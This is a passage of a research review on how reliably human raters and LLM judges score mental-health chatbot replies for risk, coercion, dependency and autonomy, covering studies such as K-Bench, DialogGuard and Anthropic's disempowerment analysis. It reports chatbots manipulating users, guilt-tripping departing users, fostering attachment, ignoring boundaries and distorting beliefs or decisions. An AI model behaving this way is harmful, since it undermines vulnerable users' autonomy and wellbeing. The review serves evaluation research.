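Some of the judge's errors came from how the researchers asked the question. In the larger set, 65 replies already contained a crisis number, but the judge marked 55 of them as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it correctly answered yes for 54. On the reinforcement check, the judge raised 106 alarms. One of the researchers read 20 of them and found that 19 had no basis in the reply. When the judge could write out its reasons, the number of alarms fell to 35.

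### From spotting a risk to rating the reply

For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (July 2026), Areias, Botelho and colleagues had five licensed psychologists read 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. A language model played the patients, using real accounts of mental-health problems. The psychologists labelled every user message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk to others. If they saw a risk, they also rated how the chatbot handled it.

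| What the psychologists judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Type of risk in the conversation, if any | 0.79 |
| Type of risk in each message, if any | 0.60 |
| Whether the chatbot's safety response was proportionate | 0.43 |
| How well the chatbot preserved rapport | 0.30 |

The last two figures come from only 74 conversations, so they are imprecise. But the drop from the first figure to the last is large, and autonomy support and coercion risk are more like the bottom two rows than the top one.

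The psychologists also disagreed about when the risk began. Where at least two of them saw a risk (426 conversations), they marked its start at the same turn in 61.3% of conversations, one turn apart in 13.4% and further apart in 25.4%. A scorer that raises an alarm one turn after the labelled onset may therefore be doing no worse than a psychologist.

Areias and colleagues tested a safety system in which a classifier with 4 billion parameters passes suspicious messages to a larger model. The system detected 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the risky messages. Its first alarm matched the labelled onset in 55.3% of risky conversations, came early in 1.9% and late in about 35%. Some of this delay must come from the labels, because the researchers dated the onset from the first psychologist to see a risk. Most individual psychologists would therefore have been on time or late by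 the same standard.

They also counted a message as risky if even one psychologist thought so, arguing, reasonably, that a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. When they required a majority instead, the system's precision for harm to others fell from 0.84 to 0.55, while its results for self-harm barely changed. Nearly three in ten of its alarms about harm to others were therefore correct only under the one-psychologist rule.

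Raters agreed even less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to mental-health messages on eight aspects of safety and quality. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight aspects. If the errors were random, a perfect scorer's correlation with one psychiatrist's ratings could be at most about 0.29 on the least reliable aspect and 0.54 on the most reliable. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where errors are most dangerous.

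The psychiatrists disagreed systematically, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on the five-point scales. Some of this may be because some raters are stricter than others, which a developer can correct by measuring each rating against that rater's own average. But in interviews the psychiatrists also described different priorities. One approach put safety first, another put user engagement first, and a third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings into a compromise erases the professional views behind them. Three people are too few to show how common each view is, but their results are a good reason to doubt that recruiting more experts would resolve the disagreement.

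Even so, people can label some psychological harms reliably. When De Freitas and colleagues had two raters look for emotional manipulation in companion apps' replies to a goodbye, alpha was at least 0.91 for every app. *ChatbotManip* reports only 0.23 for guilt-tripping, although its annotators also had definitions of the tactics. The most likely explanation is that a user who says goodbye has made it clear they are leaving, so a line that tries to keep them there is easy to recognise. The makers of a coercion scorer could probably get better labels by asking narrow questions of this kind, such as whether a reply invents a deadline after the user has declined, than by asking how coercive the reply is on a scale from 1 to 5.

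### When a judge appears to beat the clinicians

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) reports that its LLM judge, GPT-4o with a 47-item rubric, agreed with clinicians more often than the clinicians agreed with one another. The benchmark tests chatbots in conversations with simulated patients about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse.

The raters were six clinicians, some still in training, from clinical psychology, counselling psychology and systemic psychotherapy. Each learned the rubric and rated five practice transcripts. Two of the researchers rated the same transcripts and went through the results with each clinician individually, explaining the expected answers. The clinicians then rated 151 transcripts, with at least three independent ratings for each. The most common answer to each item became the consensus, and the two researchers settled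 ties and reviewed discrepancies.

| | Clinicians with one another | Judge with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of suicide risk | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| Exploration of risk | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| Clinical judgement | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Autonomy and boundaries | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| All seven dimensions | 89.4% | 94.2% |

Training of this kind probably improves agreement, partly because it teaches everyone the same conventions. But the two columns are not comparable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a consensus is easier to match than another individual rater, because averaging has removed much of the individual raters' error.

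By a rough calculation, the judge's true advantage over a single clinician could be anything from about half a percentage point to almost five points. The lower figure follows if all items are yes-or-no questions of equal difficulty and clinicians make independent errors. In that case, two clinicians who agree 89.4% of the time must each be right 94.4% of the time, and the majority of three is right 99.1% of the time. A fourth clinician would then match that majority on 93.6% of items, compared with 94.2% for the judge. The higher figure follows if all the disagreement comes from items that split clinicians evenly, because the fourth clinician would then match the majority only 89.4% of the time.

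To address this, He and colleagues hold out each rater in turn, compare that person with the median of the others, and use the result as the baseline for the judge. They applied this method to three sets of ratings from software engineering, including ratings of how well a summary describes a piece of code. The judges that had done best in the original studies all scored below the human baseline overall. Some had appeared to beat people on the most disputed items, but on code summaries a human rater put in the judge's place showed the same advantage. Selecting items on which a panel disagrees makes its members look worse than an outsider.

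Fairer comparisons in mental health suggest a large model can judge about as well as an additional human rater. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion apps, Gemini 3 Flash's labels for messages and replies agreed with one author's at a kappa of 0.70 and with another's at 0.59, while the two authors agreed with each other at 0.66. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), adding GPT-4o to a panel of clinicians changed the panel's reliability by only 0.01, to 0.76.

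The most relevant K-Bench result for an autonomy scorer is the judge's perfect agreement on autonomy and boundaries, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Vowels and colleagues report raw agreement but no kappa. The judge gave the 125 chatbot configurations on their leaderboard an average of 99.4 out of 100 on this dimension. If the 151 transcripts were similar, a judge that approved every transcript would also have matched the consensus almost perfectly.

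The 94.2% also covers all 151 transcripts, including those the researchers used to improve the judge's instructions. They set others aside for testing but do not report a separate result for them. Outsiders can't calculate one because Vowels and colleagues keep the transcripts and ratings private, a sensible precaution against developers training on the test. An independent check would be especially useful, though, because one of the two lead researchers heads technology at Kivira Health, which helped fund the work.

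### Two judges of relational harm

Lyu's and K-Bench's teams focused mostly on crises. *DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2026) tested LLM judges on five kinds of harm: privacy violations, discrimination, mental manipulation, psychological harm and insults. Its rubric defines mental manipulation partly as guilt, pressure and tactics that undermine the user's autonomy. The judge rates each kind of harm from 0 (no concern) to 2 (clear violation).

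Luo and Laban compared four procedures. In the first, a single judge gives one score. In correction, a second judge sees the first judge's score and reasons, then gives its own score, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. In debate, one model argues that the reply is harmful, another argues that it is safe, and a third decides. In voting, the same judge rates the reply 10, 20 or 40 times, and the majority rating is used.

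The test replies and their human labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of single question-and-answer exchanges. Luo and Laban describe 200 harmful and 200 safe replies for each kind of harm. But every accuracy they published is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would be very unlikely with 400 replies, so the total for each kind was probably 200. The error rates below follow from the accuracy and F1 they report for manipulation with the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

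| Procedure | Accuracy | Manipulative replies missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 77.0% | 5% | 41% |
| Correction | 80.0% | 6% | 34% |
| Debate | 62.0% | 1% | 75% |
| Voting (10 ratings) | 76.5% | 5% | 42% |

All four procedures catch nearly all harmful replies but raise far too many false alarms. Even with correction, a third of safe replies would trigger a warning about manipulation. Voting takes ten times as much computation as a single judge and doesn't improve the results here, presumably because a judge that misclassifies a reply once usually does so again. A panel of different models isn't necessarily better. For replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports that a single judge agreed slightly better with the human consensus than a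 jury of several.

When Luo and Laban varied the first judge's weight in the correction procedure from 0 to 1, performance hardly changed, even though the second judge has no influence on the score at a weight of 1. The first judge, unlike the single judge, has to give reasons. This may account for most of the improvement, which Luo and Laban credit to the interaction between the two judges. Asking for reasons also accounted for many of the false alarms in Lyu and colleagues' study.

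Twelve practitioners, including clinical psychologists, also tried DialogGuard in a usability study, and most said they would use it to test new chatbot instructions. Nobody compared their ratings with the judges', so the accuracy figures depend entirely on the labels in the public collection.

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, built a judge for parasocial attachment, a one-sided bond with a persona that is similar to dependency. Their "chaperone" is Claude Opus 4.1, which reads the conversation after every message and answers five times whether the conversation shows a parasocial relationship. If all five answers are yes, the system blocks or rewrites the reply.

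The test set was 30 dialogues written by Claude. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a flattering chatbot without one, and ten showed neither. Each label came from the instructions for writing the dialogue, and no human rated the dialogues. The chaperone made no errors when all five answers had to be yes for it to flag a dialogue. When a majority was enough, it wrongly flagged 6 of the 20 harmless dialogues, all of them flattering ones. When one yes was enough, it wrongly flagged 12.

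Making no errors on so few dialogues is weak evidence, compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26% and a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The dialogues also seem to have been easy. The chaperone blocked the parasocial ones after an average of 2.2 messages, once because the user's opening message called the chatbot the only source they trusted. The same model family wrote and judged the dialogues, so the result may show only that Claude can detect parasocial relationships as Claude writes them.

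A false-alarm rate that looks acceptable for single replies can be too high when a scorer runs on every turn of a long conversation. Under the majority rule, only 14 of the 200 checks on flattering dialogues (7%) gave a false alarm. But each dialogue went through 20 checks, so those 14 were enough to block six of the ten dialogues.

### Training a small scorer on such labels

A developer who wants to train scorers for autonomy, dependency, coercion and supportiveness should first measure how well people agree on each one. An overall figure would hide a gap like the one Areias and colleagues found between recognising a risk and rating rapport. The developer should then measure the scorer's agreement with people separately for each quality, using a held-out rater as the baseline. Manir and Oates can't provide this comparison because their pilot had one annotator, and labels from templates hide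 any disagreement.

Where raters split, the developer can train on the split itself. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples, including toxic language and threats to physical safety, in which several ratings are correct because the instructions allow more than one reading. If two of three raters call a reply coercive, a soft label records this as 2/3. The error for the example becomes

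−[⅔ ln *p* + ⅓ ln(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the probability of coercion that the scorer gives. The error is lowest, at 0.64, when *p* is 2/3, and rises to 1.54 when *p* is 99%. With a majority label, the same 99% would have an error of only 0.01, so training would reward the scorer for being sure about a reply that divided the raters.

Soft labels also postpone the choice that changed Areias and colleagues' results so much. Without retraining, a developer can set a low threshold to act on one rater's concern out of three, or a higher one to require a majority. But three raters give only a crude estimate of how opinion divides, and a soft label doesn't record who disagreed. If the raters hold different professional views, as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did, it is better to keep each person's ratings and train a separate output for each. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025)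 reports that LLM judges broadly follow human ratings of supportive replies but tend to score the replies too high, so a classifier trained on their labels could let harmful replies past a fixed threshold.

Rare severe cases need separate accuracy figures, because a small classifier can have good average accuracy and still miss all of them. Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026), in *MHDash*, trained two encoders on 700 synthetic dialogues to recognise the type and severity of a user's problem. The better one identified the type correctly in 76.7% of test dialogues, compared with 32.0% for GPT-4o, given only five examples. Yet both encoders missed every severe case and every suicide attempt, while GPT-4o caught all the severe cases. Only about 30 of the training dialogues were severe, and an encoder that never predicts a rare label loses very little accuracy.

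The published percentages imply that the test contained eight severe cases. That is enough to identify an encoder that misses all of them, but too few to show that a scorer is safe, because a scorer that caught all eight could still have a true miss rate of 31%. A scorer would have to catch 59 severe cases out of 59 for us to conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%.

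## Autonomy and dependence measured in real chatbot use

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a single week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. At that rate, a developer who wanted 59 severe cases would need about 77,000 randomly chosen conversations. Users also gave the risky conversations more approval than average, which is a problem for checking an autonomy scorer against user approval.

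### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a plan to clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the land is poor scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above nature, although they don't hold that view. Or the person might know the facts and their own values but, being short of time, have the chatbot write a public comment that misstates their position.

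The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The potential for disempowerment is there, but harm occurs only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their interest. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me").

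Sharma and colleagues don't count deference alone as disempowerment, since children defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values. Someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go. Reliance is instead an "amplifying factor", as are attachment, vulnerability and treating the chatbot as an authority. These factors make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves. In Manir and Oates's system, by contrast, a higher dependency score lowers a reply's utility whatever the user wants.

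The distinction is sensible, but it limits what any scorer can do. Two users may receive the same reply, "Send it tonight", and only one of them may be acting against their own values. If nothing in the conversation reveals those values, no amount of training will let a scorer tell the two users apart, so it can at best measure the potential for a user to act against their values.

### How the researchers rated the conversations

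Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little bearing on autonomy, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233, or 7.4% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only the ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations, and nobody read the conversations themselves.

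To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations, which users had shared with Anthropic as feedback, on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels, so a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The paper reports no kappa, and with only one labeller, we can't tell whether a second person would have matched the first more closely than Opus did.

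The check is also far too small to validate rates this low. Opus gave about 1,140 conversations a severe rating for belief distortion, roughly 1% of those it rated. If it wrongly gave this rating to one harmless conversation in a hundred, errors could account for nearly all the severe ratings, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out that error rate. The first filter also removes some conversations that should be counted. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it removed 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential.

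The authority scale was meant to identify users who treat Claude as their superior, but the summaries show that in the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations, users had Claude address *them* by titles such as "Master". Opus apparently flagged submissive language regardless of who was submitting. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge such mistakes and say their results give a broad picture, not precise estimates.

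Anthropic published approximate rates for each level in its own summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted actions are the most common distortion at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level. The rating instructions probably explain this. A single reply that confirms a dangerous delusion can be enough for a severe rating on beliefs, while a severe rating on actions requires the user to hand over many decisions in different areas of life. People are unlikely to do this in one conversation, and the study examined each conversation separately. Someone who asks about their job, their marriage and their savings in three separate chats might get three mild ratings.

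The rates also depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The 8% figure is more relevant to a supportive chatbot like Manir and Oates's.

Signs of actual disempowerment were much rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These are roughly a tenth and a fiftieth, respectively, of the number of conversations with moderate or severe potential for the same kind of disempowerment. The rates are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets a message the next day has little reason to return to the same chat and say so. Most users who adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

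Anthropic's summary stresses that the users took an active part rather than being passively manipulated. They asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and Claude obliged. A coercion scorer would flag few of these replies, because nobody is applying pressure. A dependency scorer might do better, but a single drafted message looks like ordinary help.

### Why approval is a poor reference standard

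Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% had received a thumbs up. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential, whether that potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. It was below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values, but above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

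Timing may explain some of the difference. Approval across all conversations rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while flagged conversations became more common, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. If flagged conversations were twice as common from May 2025 as before, timing alone would put their approval almost a percentage point above the average. The researchers found the same pattern across topics but don't mention adjusting for the month. People who rate replies may also differ from other users, and none of the raters saw an alternative reply that left the decision to them.

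User approval would be a bad reference standard for autonomy even if it were only average. Suppose a developer checks an autonomy scorer by asking whether users like the replies it rates highly. Someone who wants to hear that their partner is "toxic" may be annoyed by a question about what they want from the relationship, because it leaves the judgment to them. The scorer should rate the question highly for that same reason, but the developer's check would count the high rating as an error.

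The same applies to human annotators. Even if the annotator in Manir and Oates's pilot had preferred every reranked reply, that would not have shown that those replies left more of the decision to the user. Ratings of autonomy itself would be better evidence, because people can dislike a reply and still recognise that it leaves the choice to them.

Users' approval can also fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through jokes, simulated emotion and talk about themselves, while others were cold and formal. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in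 the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, these versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and the gap was growing. A developer who collected ratings only after the first session would have overestimated how much people would like such a chatbot later and missed the attachment.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that their approval data may reflect a real wish to defer. A person who is exhausted, or who has thought about a decision for months, may be glad to have someone else settle it and still be glad a year later. In that case their approval is good evidence, and penalising the reply imposes the scorer's developer's idea of autonomy on them.

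The data are not enough to choose between the two readings. The low approval for distorted actions is partly circular as evidence that people come to regret deferring, because the classifier used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. Users who deferred and were content would not have appeared in this group. To count them, researchers would have to ask people some weeks later whether they still endorse what they did and the chatbot's part in it.

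### Choosing among 32 replies

If people approve of replies that take over their decisions, a system trained on their preferences might learn to produce more such replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it was much larger than the scorers in Manir and Oates's system.

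The researchers had Opus write 3,600 conversations that ended with a tempting request, for example to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies from a smaller model instructed to be validating and directive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus classified every reply by whether it supported disempowerment. The preference model chose the best of N replies, for N up to 32. For comparison, one artificial selector avoided disempowering replies whenever possible, and another always chose them.

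When N is 1, there is only one reply to return, so all three selectors return the same share of disempowering replies. The two artificial selectors diverge quickly as N grows. Suppose half of the possible replies to a prompt are disempowering. The selector that avoids them returns one only when all N replies are disempowering, and the chance of that halves with each extra reply. At N = 5, it would return a disempowering reply 3% of the time, and the selector that favours them would do so 97% of the time. The preference model's curve stayed roughly level up to N = 32, as it would if selection were unrelated to disempowerment.

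Even fairly strong selection for general quality didn't make the replies much more disempowering, which is better than the users' ratings might have suggested. But it didn't make them less disempowering either, although less disempowering replies were often available. Developers who want a chatbot to support autonomy apparently can't rely on ordinary preference training to achieve this. The prompts were synthetic and chosen to be difficult, so we can infer little about typical conversations from the result. The average could also have stayed level because opposite tendencies cancelled out. For example, the preference model might favour replies that correct false beliefs, because they are honest, but also replies that tell people what to do, because they seem helpful.

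The researchers found that Opus sometimes labelled similar replies differently, and they warn that this noise may make the measured effects larger than the true ones. That is right for the artificial selectors, which were graded by the same labels they used to choose replies. For the preference model, however, noise makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. If Opus mislabelled 20% of the replies of each kind, a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of 6. The flat curve could therefore hide a modest effect in either direction.

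The paper's examples raise a more basic doubt about the labels. In one, a user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by the afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The first reply tells them to eat something, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The second also tells them to eat and then return to the report, but adds that they know their body and their work best. Opus labelled the first reply disempowering and the second not, while the preference model scored the first much higher (0.838 against −0.139).

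The preference model's judgement seems reasonable under the study's own definition, since the user chose to defer on a small matter and the choice of lunch is unlikely to violate their values. In another example, a parent asks whether to give in to a toddler's tantrum over the television. Both replies say to hold firm, and the one judged to respect autonomy adds "you know your kid and your situation best". A scorer trained on labels like these could learn to reward that phrase regardless of the advice around it.

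### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Researchers have to follow people as well as their conversations to learn whether a chatbot makes them dependent. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did both in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They built 25 automatic classifiers, each an LLM judge with a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers look for themes such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 run only if a related broad classifier detects its theme, which saves a lot of computation because most conversations have no emotional content.

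The researchers applied the classifiers to more than 3 million conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people set off most classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth set them off regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would barely reflect this group. Over time, the emotional signals changed little or declined for many users, but became more frequent for a minority.

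About 400 of these users had also answered a survey. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is decent evidence that the classifiers measure something real about the users. This correlation doesn't show that anything ChatGPT wrote made them consider it a friend.

In a preliminary sample of everyday use, most classifiers were triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. This pattern disappeared in the controlled trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, and ChatGPT's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text. The researchers' explanation is that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. A developer who looked only at everyday use could have wrongly concluded that voice caused the difference.

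In the trial, Fang and colleagues also classified ChatGPT's replies for helpful and harmful social behaviour. It scored best in text, where it was empathetic in 47% of messages, compared with 43% in a voice designed to be engaging and 29% in a neutral voice. In text, it also reminded users of the value of human connections more often than in either voice, and it ignored users' boundaries in only 3% of messages, compared with 14% in the engaging voice. Yet after adjustment for time spent, people assigned to text ended the four weeks more emotionally dependent than those assigned to the neutral or the engaging voice, by 0.07 and 0.11 points respectively on a five-point scale.

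The adjustment for time makes it doubtful that supportive replies cause dependence. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4, so the choice of voice or text affected how long they talked. Longer use went with 0.10 points more dependence, apparently for each extra daily minute. If the extra time causes that increase, the additional 1.8 minutes would add 0.18 points for the engaging voice, more than cancelling its advantage of 0.11. It is therefore unclear which version would leave people more dependent overall.

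The effect of time is uncertain too. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so heavy use may lead to dependence, or people who are becoming dependent may talk more. Participants who were one point apart on the dependence scale after the first week were still 0.76 points apart on average at the end, a far bigger difference than any between text and voice. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, so those who stayed may not be typical.

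Among people who talked for longer each day, those assigned to discuss impersonal topics, such as saving money, became more dependent than those who could talk about anything. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving and lose confidence in their own judgement. If so, the warning signs would appear over a long run of sensible answers to practical questions, and a dependency scorer that looks for emotional language would probably rate each answer as harmless.

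### From single replies to weeks of use

Kirk and colleagues' experiment shows that a scorer could measure a behaviour correctly in every reply and still misjudge the risk. The researchers could set relationship-seeking to five levels, and in a preliminary study with 297 people, each step up increased how relationship-seeking the replies seemed by about the same amount. But attachment was highest at moderate levels and lower at the extreme, perhaps because people found so much warmth off-putting. A perfect scorer for relationship-seeking would therefore have rated the most extreme version as the riskiest, although a milder one produced more attachment.

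The increase in sadness at the end of conversations came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. A three-week study would have missed most of it. Dependence may stay hidden as long as the chatbot is available, so methods that use only conversations may fail to detect it.

Longer chat histories help, but they are hard to get. In Nguyen and colleagues' collection of donated companion conversations, the histories with usable dates covered 92 days on average, but a few very long ones raised that figure, and the median was 0.1 days, or less than three hours. Current open models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours related to overreliance satisfactorily in at least one set-up. Evidence of harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations (about 12), and no single behaviour reliably accompanied it. Combinations mattered more, for instance when someone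 who kept seeking support was also losing confidence in their own judgement and had few other people to turn to.

Attachment isn't always bad for people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey of companion chatbot users in which stronger attachment was associated with greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of self. We can't use a dependency score to decide how to weigh the greater wellbeing against the less clear sense of self.

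A score for single replies can still catch a reply that tells the user to skip dinner with their sister, and show whether a new version of a chatbot writes such replies more often than the old one. It is much less useful for predicting how dependent a particular person will become. Suppose every reply from a chatbot has a dependency rating of 2 out of 5, and one person receives five replies a month while another receives 50 a day. The average rating is the same for both, although the second person receives 300 times as many replies.

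Adding up each person's ratings would capture this difference, but the total would mostly measure how much that person uses the chatbot, which a developer can count without a scorer. To add anything to that count, the ratings would have to predict later dependence among people who use the chatbot equally often and were equally dependent at the start. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab already have most of what this test needs, because their trial recorded conversations, minutes of use and answers to dependence questionnaires for the same 981 people.

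## Filtering text with a toxicity classifier, and what human raters saw

Filtering a model's text with a small classifier can improve the text while making the classifier's remaining warnings less reliable. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used toxicity classifiers to make a language model's output less toxic, then had people rate the results. The raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but they disagreed with many of the remaining high toxicity scores. The model had also become worse at predicting text about and by marginalised groups.

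The study is old, and its 1.4-billion-parameter model continued pieces of web text instead of holding conversations, so its error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. But unlike Manir and Oates's work, it includes a second classifier for grading and thousands of human ratings.

### One classifier to filter, another to grade

The filter was a version of the encoder BERT, trained on online comments to predict what share of annotators would call a text toxic. It classified 96.8% of validation comments correctly. Like raw agreement, that figure means little unless we know what share of the comments were toxic.

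The language model wrote a continuation of a prompt, and BERT scored it. The system returned the first continuation that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none of four attempts did. This is a mild form of reranking, since choosing among four samples moves a system by at most 0.64 nats, according to the bound that Wahi cites.

A different classifier, Perspective, scored the results. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and rates text from 0 to 1 for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Welbl and colleagues also used it to clean the training data. In their strictest version, they discarded every document that scored above 0.05 and trained a new model on the remaining 22% of the collection.

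The table gives the chance that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5.

| Set-up | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strict training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| BERT filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Reporting the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic makes toxic text look more common than it was. If every toxic prompt were equally likely to produce a flagged continuation, a probability of 0.87 would mean that Perspective flagged about 7.8% of individual continuations, and 0.08 would mean about 0.3%. The improvement is large on either measure.

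However, Perspective graded models whose training data it had filtered, so the lowest figures partly reflect the overlap between selection and grading that also affects Manir and Oates's results. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that such overlap was systemic in the field. Of the 241 papers they reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They add that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data, so BERT probably made some of the same errors as Perspective.

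Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the collection of prompts that Welbl and colleagues used, a later version rated 49% fewer of them toxic. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the grading.

### What the raters saw

For the human study, Welbl and colleagues took 300 continuations from each set-up and collected at least three ratings of each from a pool of 49 annotators. They included extra continuations with high Perspective scores, because these were rare, and corrected for this in the averages. Annotators agreed moderately (alpha = 0.49).

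The average human toxicity rating fell largely in line with the average Perspective score, so the filters worked as intended. The text stayed about as grammatical and comprehensible as before. If the researchers had looked only at the averages, optimising against the classifier would have seemed a clear success.

The high scores tell a different story. After strong filtering, the raters judged most continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Rank correlations between the human ratings and each classifier show how far agreement changed:

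| Set-up | Perspective | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| BERT filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Strict training filter | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With 300 continuations per set-up, the drop from 0.49 to 0.35 is about two standard errors and could conceivably be chance. The drop to 0.17 is more than four standard errors. On toxic prompts, the correlation within Perspective's top band of scores (above 0.75) fell from 0.65 to 0.13 with the strict training filter, although that band can't have contained more than a few dozen continuations.

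The last row, which adds a third method called PPLM, doesn't fit the pattern. PPLM adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes to steer it away from predicted toxicity. It made the filtering stronger still, but the correlation returned to 0.49, possibly because only three continuations remained in the top band. That left the sample with almost none of the kind of text on which human and Perspective ratings differed most.

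It is also surprising that BERT's own filter did not reduce BERT's agreement with people. This may be because the system returned a high-scoring continuation only if all four attempts scored at least that high, which is better evidence of toxicity than a single high score.

### Why the remaining flags were less reliable

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 90 of those and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so about 67% of its flags are correct.

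Now suppose a filter reduces the share of toxic texts to 10 in 1,000. The classifier flags 9 of the 10 toxic texts and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. That share is low because the filter has removed most of the toxic text, not because the classifier has become worse.

A fall of roughly this size is realistic. When the models continued tweets, raters judged about 10% of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic, compared with 2% to 4% for the model trained on strictly filtered data. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 continuations per model and dialect. At a toxicity rate of 3%, about 36% of the flags in the example would be correct.

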